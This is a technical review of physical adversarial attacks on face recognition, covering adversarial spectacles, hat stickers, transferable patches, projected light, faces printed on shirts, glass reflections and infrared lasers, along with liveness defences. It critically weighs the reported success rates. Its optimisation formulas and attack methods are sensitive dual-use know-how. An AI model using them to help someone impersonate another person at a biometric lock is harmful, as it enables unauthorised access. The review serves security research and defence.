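These results do not show that printed glasses can open a phone. Both classifiers chose from a closed list of names, and the probability they assigned to each name was relative to the others on that list. Raw scores of 2, −3 and −3 for three people give the first a probability of about 0.99, and so do scores of 12, 7 and 7, because only the differences between scores matter. A high probability therefore means that the face resembled the target much more than it resembled anyone else on the list. A phone instead measures how close the face is to one template, which the 2016 experiment did not measure.

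The researchers had also trained the classifier to recognize the attackers. Sharif and colleagues argue that this made the attack harder, because the frames had to override a correct identification. That seems right, but it also gave them an unusually well-controlled test, with a known wearer and a network they had trained themselves.

The attackers' knowledge of the network probably mattered most. They had its full internals and could use its gradients, and the computation took about four and a half hours on a laptop. Tong and colleagues later drew adversarial frames onto digital images and tested them against five closed-list classifiers. Impersonation succeeded in 58 to 99 percent of cases when the attacker knew the classifier's internals, and in 0 to 2 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

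The 2016 paper includes one trial against a system whose internals were hidden. The group trained Face++, a commercial cloud service, on the same ten people. For each submitted image, the service returned the three most likely names with confidence scores, and a search program used these scores to improve the pattern on the glasses. All four attempted impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries respectively.

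Sharif and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of queries will not always stop an attack. This is true of a service that reports confidence scores, but a lock only accepts or rejects a face. NIST's cap on consecutive failures, normally 50, would also have interrupted most of these searches. The fastest attack needed only as many queries as there were randomly coloured glasses in the program's first batch, which suggests that some impersonations on a list of ten need hardly any computation. The trial was entirely digital, so nobody printed or wore these glasses.

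The group also did not vary the lighting or include a liveness check in the physical tests, and they used an ordinary camera. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) notes that patterns made for visible light transfer poorly to near-infrared cameras. The paper's title calls the attacks "stealthy", but the group had not tested whether people would notice the frames. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues acknowledge in a preprint of their next paper, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2017), that the earlier work only conjectured that the frames would go unnoticed.

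### Frames that look like real eyewear

Because "looks like ordinary glasses" is difficult to write as a formula, the 2019 paper trains a neural network from examples, using a technique called a generative adversarial network. A generator turns random numbers into pictures of frames, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pictures from real designs. Training the two against each other improves both, until the generator's frames look convincing.

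The group added the face classifier as a third network, which stays fixed. For impersonation, the generator then minimises

$$\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)-\kappa\sum_{z}\Big[F_t\big(x+G(z)\big)-\sum_{i\neq t}F_i\big(x+G(z)\big)\Big]$$

where $z$ is a list of random numbers, $G(z)$ the resulting frames, $D$ the discriminator's estimate that they are real, and $F_i$ the probability that the classifier assigns to person $i$. The first sum falls when the discriminator mistakes the frames for real ones. The bracket grows with the target's probability. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, it equals $2F_t-1$, so a target probability of 0.9 gives 0.8.

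This design replaces the separate terms for smoothness and printability. The group trained the generator on 16,680 images of frames, all fitted to one shape and with their colours shifted into the printer's range. Once trained, it can produce many different frames for the same attacker and target.

The physical tests were also more demanding than in 2016. They used four classifiers, built on two network designs and trained on 10 or 143 people. The training pictures included many faces with ordinary eyeglasses added, so that glasses alone would not cause errors. On video, three attackers moved their heads up and down, side to side and in a circle. The table gives the average share of video frames in which each classifier identified the attacker as the target.

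| Classifier | New frames | New frames, above threshold | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 96% | 57% | 54% |
| VGG, 143 people | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 64% | 58% | 37% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 71% | 21% | 32% |
| All twelve impersonations | 68% | 37% | 31% |

The new frames were more than twice as successful as those made by the old method, which failed completely against one of the larger classifiers. But the average of 68 percent leaves out the targets that the researchers abandoned. When an impersonation did not work, often because the generated colours were too extreme to print, they drew another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 impersonations in the table, one of which succeeded in only 3 percent of video frames. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average falls to 37 percent, or 20 percent above the threshold. The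 comparison with the 2016 method also somewhat favours the new one, because the paper compares them on targets for which the new method had worked.

Someone who wants to open a particular phone has to impersonate its owner, so the lower figures are the better guide there. The higher figures suit an office door that opens for any of several employees.

The group modelled how brightness alters the printed colours and included this in the training. Impersonation then succeeded in 61 percent of video frames on average, under lighting that ranged from a dim corridor to a bright shop. Without this modelling, one attacker's dodging success fell from 88 to 40 percent. Each degree the head turned left or right lowered the odds of fooling the VGG classifiers by about 6 percent, so a ten-degree turn nearly halved them. Colours that were harder to print also lowered the odds, which supports the original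 reason for the printability term.

To test the frames' appearance, the group asked 301 people in the United States to judge whether designs were real or made by an algorithm. Participants called real designs real 61 percent of the time, the new printed patterns 45 percent and the 2016 patterns 34 percent. The most convincing 14 percent of the new patterns did as well as the more convincing half of the real designs. The new patterns were a clear improvement on the 2016 ones, but participants saw flat pictures of frames, not frames on a face, so the study did not test whether a guard would notice the person wearing them. The group also writes in the 2019 paper that an attacker may not need to be inconspicuous to unlock a phone.

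### Defences inside the recognition software

The group also trained a network to detect adversarial images. It made no mistakes in its own test, but when the attackers designed images to fool it along with the other networks, digital impersonation still succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of attempts. A detector that performs well against known attacks may therefore offer little protection from an attacker who has a copy of it.

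In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tried to make the classifier more robust, testing it against dodging attacks that used digital versions of the 2016 frames. Standard adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand slight changes across the whole image, left accuracy below 40 percent under strong attacks, probably because spectacles make a large change in a small area. Training on images partly covered by adversarial rectangles worked much better, but Tong and colleagues found that coloured patterns on face masks could still defeat this defence in more than 70 percent of dodging attempts on four of five classifiers. None of these tests measured impersonation.

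## Stickers and printed patches against unknown models

The printed spectacles of 2016 to 2019 misled classifiers that chose from a fixed list of people and that, in the physical trials, the attackers had trained themselves. A phone or door lock is harder to attack because the match score has to reach a fixed threshold and the network is hidden. Since 2019, researchers have therefore studied whether a patch computed on one network still works on another once it is printed and worn. There is good evidence that it can for dodging (avoiding recognition), but for impersonation the success rates are mostly lower and there have been few physical trials.

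### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, printed a coloured rectangle and stuck it to the front of a hat, just above the eyes. They attacked a public ArcFace network and had full access to its internals. Their goal was dodging: the computation lowered the similarity between the wearer and a photograph of the same wearer. They never tried to make anyone pass as a chosen person, so none of their results is an impersonation result. (Wang and colleagues say so in the text of their survey, although their table lists the sticker as an impersonation attack.)

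A flat sticker changes shape on a hat, so before each comparison the program curved the pattern along a parabola without stretching it, tilted it, and laid it over a photograph of the wearer. Komkov and Petiushko penalised abrupt colour changes, as the designers of the spectacles had, but left out the printability score because it made no difference in their experiments.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore the stickers. Nine of them then had a similarity of about 0.2 or less to their own photograph, and in most cases the sticker had lowered the score by more than 0.5. The two smaller drops were both for children under ten, whom the network recognised less well even without the sticker. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it would depend on the threshold. On one benchmark, the threshold for ArcFace ranged from 0.328, for a false accept rate of one in ten, to 0.823, for one in a thousand.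 A score of 0.2 is below all of these thresholds.

With the sticker on, nearly every wearer looked more like some stranger in a set of 1,000 than like themselves. A closed-list system might have returned that stranger's name, but nobody had chosen the stranger as a target.

The stickers worked less well when head position and lighting changed. When four of the wearers tested this, the similarity to their own photographs rose, though it stayed well below normal. The stickers also had a weaker effect on other face networks. An attacker facing an unknown lock has to overcome both problems.

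### Averaging over positions and lighting

For changing conditions, attackers use a method called expectation over transformations. It looks for the patch with the best average score over many simulated views:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim T}\big[\,s\big(g(x_p),t\big)\big]$$

Here $x_p$ is the attacker's face with patch $p$ on it, $t$ is the target's template, and $g$ is a random change drawn from a set $T$ of shifts, rotations, and changes in size and brightness. At each step, the program applies a new batch of random changes to the current patch, computes the gradient for each resulting image, and adjusts the patch using the average gradient. For dodging, $t$ is the attacker's own template and the program minimises the objective instead.

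Suppose a lock has a threshold of 0.55. One pattern scores 0.75 in one exact position and 0.25 in four slightly different ones, for an average of 0.35. Another scores 0.58 in all five. The method picks the second pattern, despite its lower peak, because its average is higher, and that pattern opens the lock from all five positions. But a higher average does not always mean that a pattern opens the lock more often. A pattern that scores 0.50 everywhere never opens it, while one that alternates between 0.70 and 0.25 has a lower average and opens it half the time.

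The method protects a patch only against the changes its designer simulated. According to the survey *Face De-Identification*, early patches were much less successful in realistic photographs because their designers had not simulated the camera's image processing.

### Carrying a patch to a network the attacker cannot see

A patch can also fit one network too closely. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) computed digital patches shaped like a spectacle frame on an ArcFace network and tested them on other networks. Allowing larger changes to the pixels made impersonation of the other networks more successful up to a point, then less successful because the additional changes exploited peculiarities of the ArcFace network.

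To fix this, they allowed only patterns that look like parts of a face. They took a generator, a network trained to produce pictures of faces, and searched for the output that worked best as a patch. On two unseen networks, impersonation success rose from 37 to 58 percent of image pairs (CosFace) and from 27 to 46 percent (FaceNet). When they used a generator trained on pictures of cars instead, the patches fooled the known network in 98.5 percent of cases but the unseen ones in only about 10 percent. A patch's complete success against one network is therefore weak evidence that it will fool another. Face-like features transfer better, presumably because all face networks have learned to respond to them.

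Computing the patch against several networks at once has a similar effect:

$$\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{g\sim T}\big[\,s_i\big(g(x_p),t_i\big)\big]$$

Each of the $m$ networks has its own score $s_i$ and its own embedding $t_i$ of the target. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network raises only that network's score. If all $m$ networks detect the target's features in a pattern, it raises every score, and the attacker hopes that the lock's network will detect them too.

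### EAP: a printed patch for impersonation

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *EAP*, combined random transformations with several networks to make an impersonation patch that covers the region around the eyes. To compute the patch, they pasted the target's eye region onto the attacker's face, then changed the pixels to raise the similarity further.

The first tests used digital images of 500 pairs of people from each of two photo collections. Patches computed on a single network made 16 others accept the attacker as the target in 91 percent of pairs on average, and in at least 82 percent on each network. Random shifts, rotations and changes of size accounted for much of this success. Adding them to an earlier method raised its average from 60 to 88 percent.

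The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The thresholds allowed one false accept in 1,000, ten times NIST's limit for logging in. The networks also came from one public collection and shared a training method with the network used to compute the attack. When Liu and colleagues varied the training method of one compact network, the attack's success rate ranged from 73 to 89 percent on the higher-quality photographs.

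Part of the success needed no computation, since pasting the target's eye region onto the attacker without further changes passed in 39 percent of pairs. The shape of the patch mattered even more. The table gives the share of image pairs in which impersonation succeeded, for other shapes and three networks.

| Shape of patch | On the network used to compute it | On the other two networks |
|---|---|---|
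| Spectacle frame | 69–75% | 4–24% |
| Scattered stickers | 30–37% | 5–16% |
| Respirator over nose and mouth | 100% | 37–61% |

The small shapes that a person could most easily wear in public transferred worst. The 91 percent figure is for a patch that replaces the eyes and their surroundings, and it doesn't apply to glasses or small stickers.

Liu and colleagues also submitted digital images to five commercial services, this time with patches computed on 21 networks together. The services return a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the paper reports the average score, not the share of images accepted. The first column of figures shows the scores for a faint digital perturbation that rarely fooled even the open networks.

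| Service | Faint perturbation | Patch computed on 21 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 45 | 76 |
| Baidu | 31 | 74 |
| Tencent | 15 | 51 |
| Microsoft | 12 | 55 |
| Huawei | 51 | 90 |

Scores from different services are not comparable. The patch raised Microsoft's score slightly more than Huawei's, even though Microsoft's reached only 55 and Huawei's reached 90. Without a threshold for each service, the averages don't show how many attackers would have got in. Using several networks raised the average over all five services from 57 to 69, and a more elaborate way of combining the networks' gradients added only 0.2 points.

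For the physical trial, the team printed patches, stuck them to an attacker's face and photographed him with a phone at several positions. In one position, all five services gave scores above 70. The published results cover only one attacker and one target, and this pair may have been easy, since Tencent and Microsoft averaged only 51 and 55 across the digital pairs. The trial also compared photographs and did not test a lock with a liveness check. It shows that a printed patch can raise the score on unseen commercial networks, but it is too small to estimate a success rate.

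### Why dodging rates do not predict impersonation rates

Dodging recognition means lowering the attacker's similarity score against their own template. This does little to raise their score against the target's template, which impersonation requires.

Suppose a person scores 0.70 against their own template and 0.02 against that of a phone's owner. A sticker that lowers the first score to 0.15 hides them well, but it isn't computed to raise the second, which probably stays near zero. The cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a score of 0.55 by luck would be more than twelve standard deviations above zero. Real faces are not spread evenly over the sphere, so the odds are somewhat better than this suggests, but still very small.

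Xiao and colleagues tested both goals on 400 pairs of photographs each, using the same spectacle-shaped area and the same ArcFace network to compute the patches. The table gives the share of digital images that achieved each goal.

| System attacked | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (known to the attacker) | 99.8% | 100% |
| CosFace | 61% | 58% |
| FaceNet | 94% | 46% |
| Face++ | 80% | 34% |
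| Aliyun | 99% | 17% |

Dodging and impersonation are equally easy on the known network, but their success rates differ when the patch has to transfer to unseen systems. The difference is largest for Aliyun, a commercial service that is the easiest of the unseen systems to dodge but the most resistant to impersonation. A strict matching threshold would produce this pattern, because raising the threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

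Impersonation can also succeed more often than dodging. When patches were computed on CosFace with an earlier method and tested against ArcFace, dodging worked in 0.25 percent of cases and impersonation in 45.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues had set each open network's threshold to minimise its errors on ordinary photographs. ArcFace's threshold may have been low enough that the attacker was still recognised as themselves and a modest resemblance to the target also counted as a match. One rate therefore cannot be used to estimate the other, and both need to be reported with the threshold used.

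Physical conditions such as poor printing, glare and blur usually hinder impersonation more than evasion. They tend to destroy any resemblance the pattern has created, which may even help a person who only wants to go unrecognised. When one volunteer wore printed spectacles from the same study, his similarity to three targets averaged between 0.12 and 0.33 on two unseen networks. Kim and colleagues estimated thresholds above 0.5 for strict systems, so these spectacles would probably have failed at a lock using such a system.

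### Forehead patterns and phone screens

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch for dodging recognition, built without gradients. A program adds random soft-edged blobs to a blank patch, gets a similarity score from an ArcFace network after each, and keeps the blob that lowers the score most. This takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries, far more than a lock would allow, so the attacker has to run them on a public network and rely on the patch also working against the lock's model.

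In digital tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the patch hid people from ArcFace in 81 percent of cases and from FaceNet, which the program had never queried, in 86 percent. But pasting a stranger's forehead over the wearer's own hid the wearer from FaceNet in 68 percent of cases and from ArcFace in only 6 percent. Much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore come from its sensitivity to any change in the forehead area.

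Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace matched them to somebody else in 63 to 72 percent of video frames, and FaceNet in 92 to 99 percent. The match was whichever other person's face in a large photo collection came closest, so these figures, too, measure dodging. The strip just above the eyebrows caused nearly all of the effect. This fits with the hat stickers, whose computed pattern looked something like raised eyebrows.

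Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, showed the patterns on a phone screen held near the mouth instead of printing them on paper. They computed the patterns on three networks together and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48 percent of trials, or 56 percent with a version that penalised abrupt colour changes. Three earlier kinds of patch, shown on the same screen, caused failures in 24 to 28 percent of trials. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so the effect does not come only from covering the mouth.

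The smoother patterns did slightly better on the real camera, although the team had expected smooth colours to be unnecessary on a screen because the patterns don't have to be printed. The difference was ten trials in 125, from only five people, and could easily be chance. The volunteers were authorised users whom the camera stopped recognising, and nobody in the trial tried to get in as someone else.

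### Faces on T-shirts

A simpler attack is to show a picture of the target on a screen or in print. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) studies this with faces printed on clothing. The attack uses no adversarial perturbation, so the attacker doesn't need to know the network or make a perturbation transfer to it. A jacket can hide the shirt until the last moment, and a hand or object under the shirt can give the flat picture some depth.

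In an earlier study, two face recognition systems accepted about 99 percent of impersonation attempts that used a face printed on a shirt. That figure assumes that the system compares the printed face and not the wearer's own. A later study tested how often this might happen, using 1,608 pictures of eight people wearing 100 different shirts. Three face detectors found the printed face almost every time, but they usually found the real one as well. Looking away or wearing a medical mask rarely prevented the detectors from finding the real face. Only covering it with both hands worked reliably, reducing its detection rate to 8 percent. A guard would probably notice this, but it might go unnoticed at an unattended terminal.

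Conventional liveness detection examines only the cropped face. The best of five such methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5 percent on these shirts, which means it missed about one attack in eight at that threshold. Ibsen and colleagues' program uses the whole image instead. It finds the outlines of the person and of every face, then measures how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the person. This distance is larger for a face printed on the chest than for a real face, which starts near the top of the body. Hiding the real face makes no difference, because the program can still detect the person's body.

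This check separated all the attacks from all 152 genuine pictures. But those pictures showed only 19 people, all in front of a white wall, and even if the 152 successes were independent, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. The check could also raise false alarms when more than one person is in view, for example when a child stands beside an adult. It does not detect a picture held in front of the attacker's own face, so Ibsen and colleagues suggest combining it with ordinary liveness detection. It seems best suited to gates and robots whose cameras capture most of the body. On the gesture-controlled drone, the whole-person detection that Salih and colleagues proposed for linking hands to faces could also be used for this check.

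### How much of this reaches a real door

Most researchers have tested patches by photographing the wearer and submitting the pictures to a network or online service. Wang and colleagues list 26 studies that used such laboratory settings and only four that tested complete systems, such as phones, in uncontrolled conditions. They classify three of those four as dodging attacks. The fourth was an impersonation attack, but it used a 3D-printed mesh over the face instead of a flat patch. *Face De-Identification* describes flat accessories as less effective against commercial systems and easier for liveness checks to detect. It also notes that the field has no standard test across different systems and thresholds.

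Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people in the industry, who ranked patches among the three most harmful kinds of attack. They thought patches were harder to use than coloured light, because the pattern needs careful computation and its size and position are difficult to get right. The survey is weakened by the fact that the coloured-light attack, which was rated highest, was the researchers' own.

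Cao and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attack can succeed far less often against commercial products than in the laboratory. Under coloured light, their printed portraits fooled a research liveness detector in up to 96 percent of photographs, but two commercial detectors in only 10.6 and 3.2 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the team could not adapt the colours to the commercial products and chose them at random. Some of the obstacles also would not affect a patch. For example, a requirement to show the area around the face exposed the edges of the paper, but someone wearing a patch has a real head around it. However, one product also rejected many pictures for unusual lighting before it examined the face. A patch would have to pass checks like this too, and tests that submit photographs directly to a recognition network do not include them.

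## Projected images and invisible light

An attacker using printed patches needs a new print for each target. With a projector, the attacker only has to change the image, and there is no paper on the face that a liveness check might recognise. But the attacker has to account for ambient light, skin colour and the shape of the face.

### Light can only add

A camera pixel records the light that a small area of skin reflects. When a projector adds to the light in the room, the value in colour channel $k$ is

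$$c_k=\int\big(A(\lambda)+P(\lambda)\big)\,\rho(\lambda)\,\sigma_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $A$ is the room light at wavelength $\lambda$, $P$ the projector's light, $\rho$ the share of light that the skin reflects and $\sigma_k$ the sensitivity of channel $k$. Since $P$ cannot be negative, a projector can only brighten skin, but a computed perturbation usually requires darkening some pixels as well. Suppose one pixel must rise from 150 to 190 and its neighbour must fall from 150 to 110. The projector can produce the first change, but the second pixel stays at 150. The attacker can make that pixel look darker by comparison by brightening everything around it, but this uses up part of the projector's limited brightness.

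Room light also reduces the contrast of the projected pattern. If the projector adds 40 units of light to skin that already reflects 100, the spot is 40 percent brighter than the skin around it. In a room four times as bright, the same 40 units make it only 10 percent brighter. Adjusting the camera's exposure does not restore the contrast.

The shape of the face causes a separate problem because the projector and the camera are usually in different positions. A straight projected line appears bent in the camera's image where it crosses the nose, and the bend changes when the head turns.

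### Fifty people in front of a projector

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) tested whether such an attack was feasible. The team, from Visa and Michigan State University, used a webcam, a commercial projector and 50 volunteers in a room with fixed lighting.

To calibrate the pattern's position, software first matched facial landmarks between the camera's view and the projected scene, or the attacker marked three or four points by hand. A matrix computed from these points then moved the pattern to the right part of the face. A simple matrix can correct shifts, tilts and changes of size, but it treats the face as nearly flat, so it cannot adjust for the shape of the nose.

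Colour calibration deals with the distortions of the two devices. Let $x_0$ be the attacker's real face, $x$ the camera's picture of it and $h$ the computed pattern. $C$ and $G$ describe how the camera and projector change colours, and $\Upsilon$ is the correction that the attacker needs:

$$C\big(x_0+G(\Upsilon(h))\big)=x+h$$

If the camera adds colours together, the left side splits into $C(x_0)$, which equals $x$, and $C(G(\Upsilon(h)))$. The two $x$ terms cancel and leave $\Upsilon=(C\circ G)^{-1}$. The attacker therefore has to send the projector colours that come out right after both the projector and the camera have altered them. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this correction by projecting test colours onto a white background and photographing them. But skin is not white, and the equation allows negative values of $h$, which no projector can produce.

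The pattern also had to be ready quickly, while the attacker stood in front of the camera. Expectation over transformations, the averaging method used for patches, computes a gradient for each of many simulated views. Nguyen and colleagues instead averaged the shifted, rotated and rescaled pictures and computed one gradient for the blended face. This is faster but less exact, because the score of a blended face is not the average of the separate scores. The program therefore also included the original picture in the calculation.

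The table shows the share of impersonation attempts that succeeded. The team had full access to the networks FaceNet and SphereFace. It did not know the internals of the commercial system, which it attacked with patterns computed on FaceNet.

| Target | Attempts per system | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan Atkinson | 25 | 92% | 84% | 60% |
| Taylor Swift, Michael Phelps or Albert Einstein | 15 | 93% | 80% | – |
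| The attacker's five closest matches in a photo collection | 50 | 88% | 78% | – |

Choosing a target who resembled the attacker gave no apparent advantage, but the groups were too small to rule one out. Dodging worked in all ten attempts on each open network and in seven of ten on the commercial system.

Nguyen and colleagues used a threshold that allows one false accept in 10,000, which matches NIST's limit for logging in and is stricter than the thresholds in many patch studies. However, they counted an attempt as successful if any image taken during about 30 seconds passed. If the software compared 25 images a second, an ordinary stranger would have 750 chances and would pass at most about 7.5 percent of the time. The light therefore clearly had an effect, but the success rates are per attempt, not per image. The result for the commercial system comes from 15 successes in 25 attempts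 against one target, so the true rate for that target could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 77 percent.

Attempts failed when strong room light overpowered the projector, when the image was out of focus, when the attacker turned too far, or when the light covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected it. Lighting only the cheeks or forehead tended to work better. The team left tests of liveness detection to later work, but suspected that checks designed for printed photos and masks would not stop changing light.

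### Smaller losses between computer and camera

Later researchers tried to account for the distortions when computing the pattern. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) adapts the pattern to the resolution and colours of the equipment, so the attack depends less on detail that the projector or camera would lose. In tests under fixed office lighting with five people and five artificial heads or masks, similarity scores fell by an average of only 14 percent from the digital attack to the physical one.

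A 14 percent loss makes an attack fail only if the digital score was close enough to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, a pattern that scores 0.70 digitally would fall to about 0.60 and still pass, while one that scores 0.62 would fall to 0.53 and fail. The attacks succeeded almost every time at lenient thresholds. For the commercial services Face++, Baidu and Tencent, the study gives only average confidence scores. Artificial heads also keep still, which makes the light easier to align. The tests did not include a liveness check.

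*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) modelled in more detail how a projected pattern appears in the camera's picture. The program first computes a three-dimensional texture for the face instead of a flat pattern. It then predicts the recorded colours from the projector's spectrum, the spectrum of sunlight and the reflectance of skin, much as in the formula above. This corrects the mismatch between white test surfaces and skin. But the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) specifies a reflectance curve for Asian skin and the method uses the spectrum of sunlight, so other skin tones and rooms lit by lamps would presumably need different curves.

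The other addition deals with the processing inside a camera, which adjusts contrast, corrects colours and removes noise before the picture reaches the face network. Removing noise can also remove part of an adversarial pattern. The attacker cannot follow the gradient back through these steps because ordinary camera software does not provide one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 2,270 pairs of images to imitate the processing under varying settings. This network has gradients, so the program can use them to search for a pattern that survives the processing.

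The attacker aligns the projection by matching the eyebrows, eye and nose in the pattern with their own. The program also shifts and rotates the pattern at random during the computation to allow for small errors. Liu and colleagues report that alignment problems were negligible in 50 physical tests, but neither the abstract nor the supplement gives a success rate.

They expect light to pass liveness detection more easily than a mask because it leaves the face uncovered. This is plausible for checks that look for paper edges or hidden skin, but less convincing for checks that examine the lighting, such as those that flash coloured light or the one that rejected many of Cao and colleagues' coloured-light pictures. The abstract and supplement contain no liveness results that would settle the question.

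### The victim's picture on a plain head

A simpler attack is to project the victim's own face. *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes projecting pictures and videos of a person onto a plain silicone face. The attacker doesn't need to compute an adversarial perturbation or know anything about the recognition network, because the camera records the victim's features. Unlike a photo or screen, the silicone face also has a nose that stands out from the cheeks. The same cheap head and projector can be used to impersonate any number of victims.

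The team recruited 128 volunteers and tested the face matching services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The team set the match threshold at 50 percent similarity because pictures of the same volunteer scored about 96 to 100 percent on average, and pictures of different volunteers scored 31 to 33 percent. The table shows the share of photographs of the projected face that each service accepted as the victim.

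| Service | From the left | From the front | From the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 37% | 75% | 34% |
| Amazon | 93% | 95% | 91% |
| Face++ | 97% | 98% | 97% |

These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The gap between genuine and false pairs is wide enough that an operator could set the threshold well above 50 percent, and the paper does not report how many projected faces would still pass. The study also appears to have used the same photographs of the volunteers for enrolment and for making the projected videos. An attacker working from social media pictures would have a poorer match.

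The services ran without their own liveness checks, so Zhou and colleagues built three simple ones and compared the silicone face with a video of the victim on a flat screen.

| Liveness check | Projected face accepted | Flat screen accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a smile | 97.9% | 1.3% |
| Compares the phone's movement with the movement of the nose in the picture | 92.3% | 0% |
| Examines the texture of the skin | 30.3% | 3.0% |

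The smile test provides little evidence about the silicone, because the projected video was made with software that transfers another person's expressions to the victim's face, while the screen showed the original, unsmiling face. A screen playing the altered video would presumably have shown a smile too.

The movement test shows the benefit of real depth. When a phone moves sideways in front of a solid face, the nose shifts relative to the cheeks, which does not happen on a flat screen. But this test uses an ordinary camera and checks only whether the face has depth, not whether its shape matches the victim's. A phone with a depth camera might check the shape too, so the 92 percent figure does not apply to such phones.

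Texture was the best of the three defences, though it still let through almost a third of the fakes. Zhou and colleagues expect a sharper projector and more realistic silicone to raise that share, but they did not test this.

### Listening for moving lips

Their own defence, FaceLip, uses sound because a projector can only imitate what a camera sees. The user speaks a short passcode, aloud or silently, while the phone plays three tones too high for most people to hear and records the echoes. As the lips move, the length $d$ of the sound's path changes, and with it the phase of the echo:

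$$\phi=\frac{2\pi f d}{v}$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the tone and $v$ is the speed of sound. A 20-kilohertz tone has a wavelength of about 17 millimetres. If the lips move one millimetre towards the phone, the sound's round trip shortens by about two millimetres and its phase changes by about 42 degrees, which a phone can detect.

FaceLip first checks whether real lips moved. A mouth in a video produces no changing echo because only the picture moves. The software then compares the movement with recordings of the enrolled user speaking the passcode, in case an attacker moves their own lips. It picks new frequencies for every attempt, so an old recording of the echoes will not match.

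The team tested FaceLip with 44 people and made 660 attempts with each kind of attack. With a four-character passcode, the system accepted 3.6 percent of attempts with a video on a screen, 6.3 percent with the projected face, and 8.0 percent by people who wore adversarial glasses and imitated the victim's lip movements. Android's limit for its top class is 7 percent.

FaceLip would need a limit on the number of attempts. At a success rate of 6.3 percent per attempt, an attacker would have about a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries were independent. The check on the user's lip pattern had an equal error rate of 6.2 percent in the laboratory, so at that setting it would reject about one genuine user in sixteen. The team tested only distances of 18 to 26 centimetres, which suit a phone but not a robot or a gate that recognises people from a metre away.

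### A reflection between face and camera

The attacker can also add light after it has left the face. In *Ghost Attack*, a tilted pane of glass reflects a picture of the target into the camera, which sees the attacker through the same pane. The recorded image is

$$I_{\text{captured}}=(1-R)\,I_{\text{attacker}}+R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

where $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9 percent in the experiment. If both faces are equally bright, the ghost supplies only 9 percent of the light. It has to be about ten times as bright as the attacker for the two to contribute equally, which gives a bright room the advantage once again.

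The experiment combined 100 pairs of faces and tested five open networks. At a threshold that lets in 5 percent of strangers, the networks matched between 0.5 and 9.3 percent of video frames to the target. ArcFace matched 6.7 percent, barely above the 5 percent expected by chance, and none at a threshold that lets in 1 percent. The paper's highest figure, almost 33 percent for ArcFace, consists mainly of frames that matched someone who was neither attacker nor target. The averages include faint ghosts as well as bright ones, so a well-adjusted ghost may do better. At the 1 percent threshold, which is still 100 times more lenient than NIST's limit, the network that matched the target most often did so in at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos.

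*Ghost Attack* also reports that three liveness detectors accepted 80 to 95 percent of frames as live with the ghost at full strength. But the "attackers" were pictures on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector is supposed to reject, and the same detectors accepted 90 to 95 percent of frames without any ghost. These detectors were therefore poor at recognising a screen. A ghost over a living face has not yet been tested against liveness detection.

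### Agile: a laser aimed at the sensor

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, sent light straight into the camera. In their attack, called Agile, the attacker wears glasses with a small infrared laser. Camera sensors respond to wavelengths of up to about 1,000 nanometres, while the eye sees little beyond 700, so the camera can record light that bystanders do not notice. (One of the two lasers described in the paper falls just inside the visible range by this definition.)

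Laser light is very regular, and as it passes through the camera's lenses it forms bright and dark rings on the sensor. In the picture, these rings look like a reddish blur around a bright dot. A weak blur shifts the face's embedding and may bring it close enough to another person's for a match. A stronger blur prevents recognition by hiding the features that identify the attacker. At still higher laser power, the software finds no face at all, which the team counts as a denial-of-service attack.

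The attacker controls little more than the strength of the blur and cannot draw the target's features with it, so whether an impersonation works depends largely on which faces the network places close to the attacker's. In a trial with 15 attackers and a database of 1,000 people, every attacker passed as at least one person in the database. Passing as a chosen person was much harder. When the 15 attackers each tried 190 power settings against five random targets, only 45 of the 14,250 combinations worked, or 0.3 percent. For two of the five targets, no attacker succeeded at any setting. Going through the settings took almost five minutes on average.

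To avoid this search, Wang and colleagues simulate the laser's rings on photographs of the possible attackers to find which one can best imitate a given target, and at what range of power. The attacker then only has to vary the laser's power within that range. The paper gives an example success rate of 80 percent within eight seconds, but this applies to favourable pairs of attacker and target and does not mean that any one person could open a given phone 80 percent of the time.

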